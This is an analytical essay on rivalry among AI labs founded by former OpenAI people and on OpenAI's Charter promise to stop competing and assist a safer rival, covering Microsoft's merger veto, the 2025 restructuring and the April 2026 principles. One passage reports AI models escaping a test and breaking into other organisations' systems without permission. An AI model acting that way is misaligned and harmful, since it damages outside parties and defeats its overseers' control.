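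Musk gave his reasons in interviews that spring and summer. In April he told Fox News that OpenAI was training its models to be politically correct, which he considered teaching them to lie, and that he would offer an alternative to Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI. His AI would seek the truth and try to understand the universe, and he thought it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because it would find them an interesting part of that universe. In July he said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, xAI would try to build it well.

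Altman had made this argument to Musk about Google eight years earlier, and Musk now applied it to OpenAI as well. Signing the letter and founding xAI are consistent, because someone can want everyone to stop and still prefer to compete if they don't. But a six-month pause at the frontier would not have held xAI back, since it had no model to pause, and would have given it time to catch up. The signature is therefore weak evidence of whether Musk would accept a delay that hurt his own company.

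Musk also did little to help other developers by sharing xAI's work. In 2024 xAI let anyone download Grok-1, the first large version of its chatbot's model, several months after introducing it. Meanwhile its spending grew rapidly. Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* puts capital spending on AI data centres and chips at $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026.

### Renting computers to a rival

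Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026 (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). That month he also called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic", but in May he leased it a supercomputer (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Musk's company had built the machine, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to train Grok. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Anthropic planned to use to serve paying subscribers, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026).

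Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". The programmer Simon Willison preserved another post in which Musk promised computing power to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Musk also reserved the right to take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Roytburg could not establish whether the contract included this. If Musk meant what he wrote, he had judged Anthropic an acceptable rival by a standard he set himself, and supplied it with the computing power it most needed.

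SpaceX also had good commercial reasons to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so helping a rival in this way was not much of a sacrifice. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and its filing for the sale, quoted by Willison (2026), disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. An analyst told Roytburg that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, far too little to keep the machine busy. SpaceX had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. Musk said he had already moved training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

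The arrangement then grew beyond spare machines, as Anthropic had also booked capacity in Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Kitson (2026) reports in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* that Anthropic is now due to pay about $3.1 billion a month. The $10 billion that Sutskever once thought would buy all the hardware for AGI would cover a little over three months of these payments. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT Home (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists agreements worth up to $120.5 billion that run into 2029. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027. Google, which Musk had co-founded OpenAI to oppose, agreed to pay a further $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs.

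Musk does not appear content to be a supplier. According to IT Home's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, he told staff that they trailed Anthropic and OpenAI, and warned that he might fire anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind. In August he briefly renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He has been cooler towards OpenAI. In November he said that SpaceX's forecasts included no future sales of computing power to it, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026). This is not a refusal to sell, so it does not prove that OpenAI failed his test.

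SpaceX is still competing with Anthropic. It continues to train its own models and plans to spend $74 billion on more data centres in Arizona and Texas. Anthropic is helping to fund a competitor by renting computers that help it stay ahead of that competitor. The deal shows that deep hostility between two developers need not stop one from supplying the other, but it is poor evidence that Musk would be willing to lose.

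### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever's doubts about Altman are at least as old as his doubts about Musk. In the message of September 2017, he and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was his primary motivation. Six years later, Sutskever joined other directors in voting to remove Altman as chief executive. When Musk's lawyers questioned him in 2025, he confirmed that he had written to those directors before the vote that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI the next month with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher.

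SSI's founders announced that it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. They said its business model would protect this work from short-term commercial pressure, but they did not criticise OpenAI by name. Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. The reasoning is that a company with customers has to keep releasing products, which takes up researchers' time and encourages haste. The founders distrusted the conditions under which the leading labs work, and this concern would apply even to a lab run by someone Sutskever trusted.

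SSI's plan meant competing to build superintelligence without competing for customers. Its founders said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By November 2025 they had raised about $3 billion, much less than their rivals were spending. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that the gap was smaller than it looked, because the larger companies used much of their computing power to serve customers. Google supplied some of SSI's computing power, and Google's parent company had also invested in SSI.

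Sutskever had become less sure about skipping products. He told Patel that the plan might change because building superintelligence could take a long time and because there was value in letting the world see powerful AI at work. Engineers had made aeroplanes safer by flying them and learning from the crashes, and he thought society would similarly need experience of advanced AI to prepare for it. This is a serious objection to the original idea. A lab that releases nothing avoids market pressure, but outsiders learn nothing from its systems and have no way to judge how careful it is. SSI had also shared very little research. When Patel asked about one of Sutskever's central ideas, how to make machines learn as reliably as people do, he said he could not discuss it freely.

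Sutskever was still more hopeful about other developers than OpenAI's founders had been in 2015. He predicted that as AI became visibly powerful, every company would grow more worried about safety and fierce competitors would begin to work together. He saw OpenAI and Anthropic's joint safety work as a small first step. He also expected the companies' strategies to converge. He wanted the first several superintelligent systems to care about sentient life, but he did not insist that SSI build them. His position comes close to the dual stance, though his standard applies more to the AI than to the company that builds it.

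If rivals are going to become careful anyway, a separate careful lab needs another justification. Sutskever argued that SSI had different technical ideas that deserved a test. A research group could test them without being an independent competitor, but he has preferred independence. When Gross left in the summer of 2025, amid reports that Meta had tried to buy SSI, Sutskever said that he was flattered by potential buyers' interest but would see the work through.

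### How distrust lengthened the list

In 2015 Altman and Musk were worried about one developer. By 2024, people who had worked together at OpenAI were running four separate labs: OpenAI itself, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, and Anthropic, which former employees had founded in 2021. OpenAI needed impressive results to attract staff and money, but those results led others to distrust it in turn. It had also trained many of the people capable of starting a competitor.

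OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Hassabis from controlling AGI, but their success helped to put him in charge of a larger organisation with a stronger reason to hurry. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, under Hassabis. Google's chief executive said that this would significantly accelerate progress.

Some of this competition would have happened without these labs. Google, Facebook and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build powerful AI, and any of them could have started the same race. More competitors help if the main danger is that one person will control AGI, as Musk feared Hassabis would, and as Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk would. If the main danger is haste, extra competitors usually make things worse, as they do in most versions of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A founder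 who adds a lab accepts more haste to reduce the risk that one person will control AGI.

None of the three labs began with a published rule for when it would stop competing. OpenAI adopted one in April 2018, two months after Musk resigned.

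## The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing

Under the Charter's heading "Long-term safety", OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". It feared that a race late in AGI development would leave no time for precautions. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, although the company's new principles from April 2026 leave the promise out, as Euronews (2026) reported.

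People also call the promise "merge and assist", but the Charter contains nothing about merging. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, argued for including the promise. According to Tech Brew's description of his notes, he wanted OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival. *An Open Letter*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Both men seem to have had a real sacrifice in mind, but a board would still have to decide when to make it and for which developer.

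### Which projects would qualify

OpenAI did not specify whose values a "value-aligned" project must share. The Charter suggests a standard elsewhere, where OpenAI promises to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". To apply that standard, a board would have to find out who owns the project, who can dismiss its leaders, which governments it works for and who would receive the profits. The board could learn much of this from company records and contracts if the rival was willing to share them.

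"Project" is also broad and could mean a company, a government programme or one laboratory inside a larger firm. If DeepMind came closest to building AGI, OpenAI's board would have to decide whether to judge Hassabis and his researchers or their owner, Google.

A project can be "safety-conscious" and still fail at safety. A board would therefore want to know how the rival behaves when caution conflicts with its other interests. OpenAI's own record on this is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's systems. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June and advised that stopping it "was not required".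 Models from Anthropic and Meta have also entered other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI's board could read "safety-conscious" so strictly that such incidents disqualify every frontier developer and the promise never applies, or so loosely that any company with a safety team qualifies. The board would do better to ask whether the world would be safer if OpenAI stood aside for this particular rival. Standing aside can be safer even when the rival is somewhat less careful than OpenAI, because competing may make both of them less careful.

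### How close, and ahead of whom

To judge whether a rival "comes close" to building AGI, OpenAI would need to know about its unreleased models, its research results and how much computing power it expects to have. The Charter gives OpenAI no right to inspect anyone else's work. A rival that wanted OpenAI to stop competing would have a reason to share this information, but it would risk revealing its best work to a company that might then keep competing. If both companies trusted an outside evaluator, it could examine their models and report only which was closer.

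The words "before we do" could mean "before we come close" or "before we build AGI". Suppose OpenAI comes close in January, a rival comes close in March, and by June the rival is likely to finish first. On the first reading, the commitment doesn't apply, because OpenAI came close first, but on the second, OpenAI should stop competing. The second reading fits OpenAI's stated reason better, since it said it feared a race between two developers that are both close.

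### Working out the trigger

Suppose a rival has the same chance, p, of building AGI in each year that it has not yet done so. Its chance of succeeding within two years is

1 − (1 − p)²

A rival with a 30 per cent chance of success each year has a 51 per cent chance over two years (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), which meets the suggested condition. At 29 per cent a year, the two-year chance is 49.6 per cent, which is too low to meet it. The threshold is about 29.3 per cent a year. Nobody can forecast AGI this precisely, so a board that wanted to keep competing could easily defend an estimate just below the threshold. A rival whose yearly chance varies can also qualify, since 20 per cent this year and 40 per cent next year gives 52 per cent over the two years.

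A board would also have to decide what counts as "success". If it means building AGI safely, a rival with a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and an 80 per cent chance of making it safe has a 48 per cent chance of success. A modest doubt about safety would then release OpenAI from its promise, even though the rival was more likely than not to build AGI.

Suppose three careful, well-intentioned labs have all made the same promise, and each has a 30 per cent chance a year of building AGI. Each then has a 51 per cent chance of building it within two years if it keeps going, so every lab sees two others that meet the condition. If all three stop and offer to help, no one is left building AGI. The Charter has no rule for choosing which lab should continue, and the words "before we do" don't settle it, because none of the three is ahead. If the labs read those words as requiring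 only a lab that is behind to stop, all three keep racing.

Defining success as building AGI first would prevent three labs from qualifying at once, since at most one can have a better-than-even chance of being first. But in this race, no lab would qualify, even though AGI is very likely to arrive. If each lab has an independent 51 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.49³, or 88 per cent. Divided equally, that gives each lab about a 29 per cent chance of being first. Labs making this kind of promise to one another would need to agree on a tie-break in advance, perhaps by letting an outside body choose.

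Even in a clear case, a rival with a 51 per cent chance of building AGI within two years has a 49 per cent chance of not doing so. OpenAI did not specify whether it could start competing again if the rival stalled, became careless or changed owners. If it could not, a board would be giving up its own project for a rival that was only slightly more likely than not to succeed in that time.

### Leading until someone else is closer

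OpenAI also claims, under the Charter's heading "Technical leadership", that it must be at the cutting edge to have influence. This is compatible with the promise to stop competing if it means that OpenAI should lead until a qualified project gets closer to AGI, then help that project. Staying near the front also makes the promise more valuable. A close second can relieve a great deal of pressure on the leader by dropping out, while a lab far behind puts little pressure on the leader and has little help to offer. A close second also understands the technology well enough to judge whether the leader is being careful.

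The two commitments conflict over money. In the Charter, OpenAI anticipated needing "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of broad benefit. It was a nonprofit in 2018, and its donors had no shares to lose. By May 2026, Altman was testifying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Even if he is right, every investor who pays for OpenAI to stay at the front would lose money if it stepped aside.

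OpenAI has much more to lose by ceasing to compete than it did in early 2025. The Fletcher School put its value at $300 billion in March 2025, and by the time of Altman's testimony it was $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit that is supposed to represent humanity would lose money too. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) warns that this financial interest gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might better serve the public. The same interest gives the nonprofit a reason to resist yielding to another developer.

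OpenAI could use its argument for technical leadership as an excuse not to yield. If advocacy achieves too little without a leading model, a lab that gives up its lead also gives up much of its influence over what happens next. Its board could always say that the lab needed to stay ahead a little longer to make the eventual winner act responsibly.

### Who would decide

The Charter does not name anyone to make these judgements. Since the restructuring of October 2025, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) has run OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit appoints its directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, the promise does not legally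 bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

Much would depend on whether yielding is a safety decision or a business decision. The memorandum requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". If yielding is such an issue, investors' losses should not count. The Charter supports treating it as one, because OpenAI placed the promise under "Long-term safety" and justified it by the need for precautions. If yielding is a business decision, the directors may weigh hundreds of billions of dollars against it. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security issues".

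The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, which would fulfill part of the promise to stop competing, but the memorandum gives it no explicit power to make OpenAI assist anyone. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. They could hardly assess a rival's secret research without borrowing experts from OpenAI, which would have to step aside if the rival were ahead.

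Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year. Some have a financial stake in OpenAI's suppliers. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, which has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI and is the chip company whose hardware Sutskever once wanted for OpenAI alone. They could lose money if OpenAI stopped training models, apart from any effect on OpenAI's own share price. The two directors who sit only on the nonprofit's board, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, would be better placed to judge whether to stop, but they could not outvote the others.

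### What assistance could consist of

OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but it needs the rival's agreement to assist. The rival may refuse because it distrusts OpenAI or objects to the conditions. If OpenAI waited for a full agreement before stopping, a failed negotiation would give it a reason to keep competing. If it stopped first, it would lose much of its power to insist on safety tests or a say in how the rival used AGI. The Charter's reference to "case-by-case agreements" doesn't specify which should come first, and working out an agreement could take much of the two years.

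Safety research would be the easiest help to give. OpenAI could publish it or send it to the rival, after checking that sharing it would reveal nothing dangerous and break no confidentiality agreement. OpenAI already promises in the Charter to encourage other developers to use such research, so it should not need to wait until a rival is close to building AGI.

Each employee would have to consent. OpenAI could lend researchers to the rival while continuing to pay them, or release them from their confidentiality obligations and encourage them to change employers. The two companies would need to agree on who owned any inventions, and OpenAI might have to compensate people whose shares lost value. The staff's refusal to join Tesla in 2018 suggests that some would prefer to go elsewhere.

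A leading rival would probably want computing power most, and OpenAI rents much of its supply. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft Azure. OpenAI could pass capacity on only if its contracts allowed subletting or its suppliers agreed. Anthropic pays SpaceX to use Colossus 1, but if OpenAI gave its capacity away for free, it would still owe its suppliers.

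Handing over model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, would require a licence and strict security. OpenAI would also have to check its obligations to Microsoft, which under the 2025 deal kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until AGI was verified or until 2030, whichever came first. A rival working closely with OpenAI would want assurance that its own secrets would not reach Microsoft. Under the California memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets, which could include its best models. Handing over the weights might also achieve little, since a rival that was ahead would already have better models.

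Withdrawing from the market would have been fairly simple in 2018. As late as July 2019, in an announcement preserved by Willison, OpenAI wrote that building a product "would mean changing our focus". Today OpenAI would have to end or transfer its customer contracts and find another way to pay for the computing power it has ordered. It could instead stop training new models but keep selling the old ones, which would preserve some income and take less business from the rival. A private agreement to leave the market to one competitor could also break antitrust law. Some of OpenAI's customers would also move to other developers, perhaps less careful ones, which would partly defeat the purpose of withdrawing.

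A full merger would need the nonprofit's consent, and the nonprofit would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

The memorandum may also let the nonprofit help a rival even if the company is reluctant. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The board could argue that helping the safest project finish is part of making AGI benefit humanity. But any access to advanced research and intellectual property must preserve their value to OpenAI, and giving the research to a competitor would probably destroy much of that value, so lending staff would be easier to defend.

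### The argument that a rival had already met the condition

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI should already have stopped competing under its own charter. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the essay's two pieces of evidence. Altman had moved his predictions for AGI closer, to about two years away, and a public ranking placed OpenAI's main GPT models behind Anthropic's and Google's. The blogger reasoned that if OpenAI expected AGI within two years and other developers were ahead of it, one of them must have a good chance of building AGI in that time.

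The inference is reasonable, but neither piece of evidence is strong enough to support it. A best guess of two years means roughly an even chance of success by then, whereas the Charter's suggested condition is a better-than-even chance. It also matters whose success Altman was predicting. If he meant that someone would build AGI, the chance must be divided among several developers. A 60 per cent chance that someone builds it first within two years could be 25 per cent for Anthropic, 15 per cent each for Google and OpenAI, and 5 per cent for everyone else. If he meant that OpenAI would build it, his forecast implies a high chance for a rival only if that rival really is further along.

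A ranking of released models is a poor guide to how close a company is to AGI. It leaves out unreleased models, and a small lead in answering questions may not bring a company much closer to a machine that can do most economically valuable work. Rankings also change quickly. If OpenAI had stopped competing with Google in March because of a ranking, it would have given way to a company whose models it had overtaken by December.

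Altman also has commercial reasons to predict that AGI will come soon, since investors will pay more for a company that seems close to it. This makes his forecasts less reliable as evidence, but if OpenAI is willing to show them to investors, its board should take them seriously when deciding whether a rival is close. The board would then need separate evidence that Anthropic or Google was value-aligned and safety-conscious, because a ranking of capabilities doesn't measure those qualities.

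The blogger did not establish that a rival had met the condition, but there was enough evidence to justify an investigation by OpenAI's board. Six months later, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm it stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

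## What became of the promise, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI did not change the wording of its promise to stop competing from at least March 2019 to April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). In those seven years it took investment from Microsoft, removed the cap on its investors' returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. It then published a new statement of principles that did not mention the promise.

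### Microsoft's power to block mergers

OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019. Dario Amodei took more than 200 pages of notes while working on safety at OpenAI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz used them in an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. They reported that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, and that Altman agreed to the first, which was to keep the stop-and-assist commitment. In June 2019, when the Microsoft deal was about to close, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. He recalled, "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

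According to the same account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and then made a colleague confirm it. Altman told the reporters that he did not remember this. Amodei now runs OpenAI's closest rival and has an interest in how people see the quarrel. But Altman's reply was about the confrontation, and he is not reported to have since disputed that Microsoft obtained the power.

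Despite the veto, OpenAI could have kept part of its promise to stop competing and start assisting. It could have ended its own training runs, published its safety research or lent out its staff without merging. Amodei's figure of 80 per cent makes more sense if he expected OpenAI to donate its resources to the rival, as Tech Brew describes. The simplest way to give another developer a whole company's researchers, computers and models is to merge with it. If the contract's definition of a merger included a transfer of most of OpenAI's assets, Microsoft could have blocked a donation as well.

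### How a veto can empty a promise

In 2018 OpenAI's board could have approved a merger with a rival without asking an investor. After the deal with Microsoft, it needed Microsoft's consent. Microsoft had made no commitment to humanity or to OpenAI's competitors, so it could refuse for purely commercial reasons.

Those reasons would have been strong. DeepMind was the rival that OpenAI's founders had worried about most, and a merger with it would have given Google technology that Microsoft had paid to develop. Microsoft would have much preferred a merger in which OpenAI absorbed a smaller lab. It could therefore approve mergers that helped OpenAI win and still refuse the only kind the Charter was about, those that let another developer win.

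An investor's veto also makes the promise cost money to keep. If Microsoft expected its stake to be worth $4 billion if OpenAI kept competing and $1 billion if OpenAI joined a rival, it would refuse the merger unless someone paid it at least $3 billion, however much safer the merger would make the world. OpenAI's board could try to find the money or ask the rival for it, but the Charter didn't provide for either.

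The veto does damage well before anyone proposes a merger. A leading developer that knows about it has less reason to show OpenAI its unreleased work, since OpenAI's board may be unable to deliver what it promised in return. A developer that does not know may count on help that never comes. The Charter was on OpenAI's website, but the public learned of the veto seven years later, from Amodei's notes. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower's goodwill lets the leader be more careful only if the leader believes in it. A leader that believed in OpenAI's goodwill because of the Charter would have been relying on an investor not to use its veto, without ever having heard from that investor.

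Microsoft may not have been thinking of the Charter when it asked for a say over mergers. Large investors often ask for this because a merger can quickly change what they own. But whatever Microsoft's motive, OpenAI's board would have had the same problem if Microsoft had later refused a merger.

The 2019 deal contained one protection for OpenAI's mission. OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so AGI stayed outside the licence and the nonprofit kept the right to govern it. But this could do little to protect the stop-and-assist commitment, which is supposed to take effect while AGI may still be two years away. Everything OpenAI had built by then would be pre-AGI, and so covered by Microsoft's licence.

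Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. OpenAI lost the strongest advocate of the promise, and Anthropic became a rival that might one day qualify for OpenAI's help under it.

### The promise as part of a structure

In 2023 Altman still cited the promise as a reason to trust OpenAI. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it, along with the cap on shareholders' returns and the nonprofit's control, as part of a structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". Altman wrote that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest and cancel the company's obligations to its shareholders if safety required it.

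The promise gave OpenAI a reason to yield, the cap limited how much investors could lose if it did, and the nonprofit's powers prevented investors from stopping the board. On paper, these arrangements together are a good answer to the objection that no company would give up a fortune to help a competitor. But Altman did not mention Microsoft's power over mergers, which, if still in force, gave one investor a way to stop the board.

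In his 2023 essay, Altman also described the promise more loosely than the Charter does. He summarised it as "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them" late in AGI development, leaving out the two-year forecast and the requirement that the other organisation be ahead. He also expected that AGI developers would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and suggested that the most advanced ones might agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

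### The superalignment computing pledge

A few months later OpenAI made a promise that was much easier to check. It set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Farrow and Marantz put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told them the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

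Four people who worked on or closely with the team said it received 1 to 2 per cent of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. The company disputes this. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

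The two percentages may not be shares of the same total. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, while the team's members may have been thinking of the larger total the company had later. For 1 to 2 per cent of the later total to equal 20 per cent of the earlier one, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow ten- to twentyfold while the team existed, so growth could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it. "Secured" might also have included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger and the shortfall worse.

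OpenAI could have kept this pledge simply by assigning the machines, without a rival's cooperation or a forecast of when AGI would arrive. Stopping to assist another developer could mean giving up nearly all of the company's computing power, when it was more valuable than ever, because of a judgement that reasonable directors could dispute. The comparison is imperfect because managers allocate computers, while the board would decide whether to yield. Still, a rival could reasonably treat OpenAI's failure to keep this pledge as evidence that it might not keep its larger promise to stop and assist.

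### The restructuring of 2025

Under OpenAI's first plan for a new structure, announced in December 2024, a public benefit corporation would have run the business, and the nonprofit would have pursued charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The plan did not mention the Charter. Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the plan and the final outcome, and concluded that the stop-and-assist commitment would have lapsed by default under the plan.

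In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would remove the profit caps. Ten days later, in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) quoted its mission from what it called "the Nonprofit's Charter". The description was accurate, since OpenAI was a nonprofit when it wrote the document, but it left open whether a new company with its own shareholders would be bound by the nonprofit's promises.

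The next month, Altman wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". Farrow and Marantz remark that this was arguably the moment when, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing. That reads too much into the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop if a careful rival came close to AGI first. Altman could believe that AI was advancing very quickly and also that OpenAI was ahead.

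In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit, settled whether the Charter would carry over to the restructured company. They obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing the restructuring. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) includes a duty to publish the Charter. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, was more explicit about following it. Her conditions, as listed by Delaware News (2025), include the company "using the principles" in the Charter to carry out its mission. A lawyer in her office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got".

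Both agreements identify the Charter by its address on OpenAI's website. If OpenAI edited the page, it would be unclear whether the company had promised to follow the text of October 2025 or the edited version. The first reading is more sensible, because the states would have gained very little from a document that OpenAI could rewrite at will.

### Whom the promise binds now

The company has therefore accepted the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, in its dealings with two states. Not For Private Gain considers this a renewed commitment and says that OpenAI risks legal action if it ignores the states' requirements. The promise is absent from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, but this is consistent with a renewed commitment if OpenAI owes that commitment to the attorneys general and the certificate covers what its own corporate rules require.

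An attorney general could accuse OpenAI of abandoning the Charter. Anthropic or Google would find this much harder, since neither is a party to the agreements and the Charter leaves the details of any assistance to be negotiated. Even an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI agreed to use the Charter's principles, and its directors could reply that they had considered the one about assisting a rival and judged that no rival was close enough or careful enough.

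The nonprofit's directors also owe separate legal duties to the mission itself. If stopping were plainly the best way to make AGI benefit humanity, a director who refused to stop for the sake of the share price could breach those duties, whatever the Charter's status. Not For Private Gain similarly argues that OpenAI's mission might, in some circumstances, require it not to compete. The attorneys general can enforce these duties and have regular chances to ask about them, because senior executives must be available to meet them at least every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year.

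While the states were preserving the promise, OpenAI was giving up much of the structure that Altman had described in 2023, which would have made the promise easier to keep. The cap was gone. The nonprofit could still insist that the mission come before profit on safety and security issues, but no longer on everything. It had also lost its reserved right to govern AGI.

Shareholders gained a way to punish directors who yielded. A two-thirds vote can dismiss a director, although shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Dismissing a director would be difficult if the nonprofit voted against it. The nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the shares, so if each share carried one vote, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support the dismissal. These would have to include shares from Microsoft, which owns 27 per cent, because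 all the other shareholders together own only 47 per cent. Microsoft could therefore protect a board that wanted to yield, or help investors remove some of its members.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft changed again on 27 April 2026. According to Willison, the October 2025 terms gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. The new licence lasts until 2032 and is not exclusive, which should make it easier for OpenAI to license its technology to another developer. The revised terms also ended the contract's special treatment of AGI. OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technological progress.

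### The principles of April 2026

The day before the new contract, Altman published *Our principles*, which lists democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of the five includes a promise to stop competing or to assist a rival.

The closest thing to the promise is in the discussion of resilience. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts", and go further with its own work only after they have "sufficiently solved" serious alignment, safety or societal problems. He also writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone. He does not say how OpenAI would recognise such a period, who would decide that a problem was sufficiently solved, or what OpenAI would do if the other developers refused to wait.

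The principle of universal prosperity gives OpenAI a reason to keep expanding. Altman argues that everyone will be able to share in the benefits of AI only if OpenAI and others build enormous amounts of infrastructure and bring its cost down. He presents buying computing power, building data centres around the world and bringing more of OpenAI's supply chain in-house as means to that end. In the Charter, OpenAI had said it would stay at the cutting edge in order to have influence over AGI, which implied that it could stop once another careful project was closer. An organisation whose purpose is to supply cheap AI to the whole world has no such reason to stop, because people would still need computers to run AGI on even if Anthropic built it first.

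Under adaptability, Altman promises to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". He does not mention the Charter, say which parts of it he left out or explain why. If he meant to cancel the stop-and-assist commitment, the document did not meet its own standard of transparency. If he did not mean to cancel it, a sentence saying so would have prevented much confusion.

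### Withdrawn or replaced

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared OpenAI's 2018 and 2026 documents for Euronews and concluded that the company would no longer step aside. But omitting the promise from a new document does not by itself cancel it, and OpenAI kept the 2018 Charter on its website. A copy from late June 2026 still contains the promise and describes the document as "the principles we use", and the page was still online in August. To take it down, OpenAI would have to break its agreement with California or persuade the state to change that agreement.

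OpenAI's conduct since April nevertheless supports Desmarais. OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, describing its work as "guided by five core principles" and directing readers to Altman's list. The company chooses to talk about these principles rather than the set that two states required it to keep. According to Tech Brew, insiders say the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm the promise.

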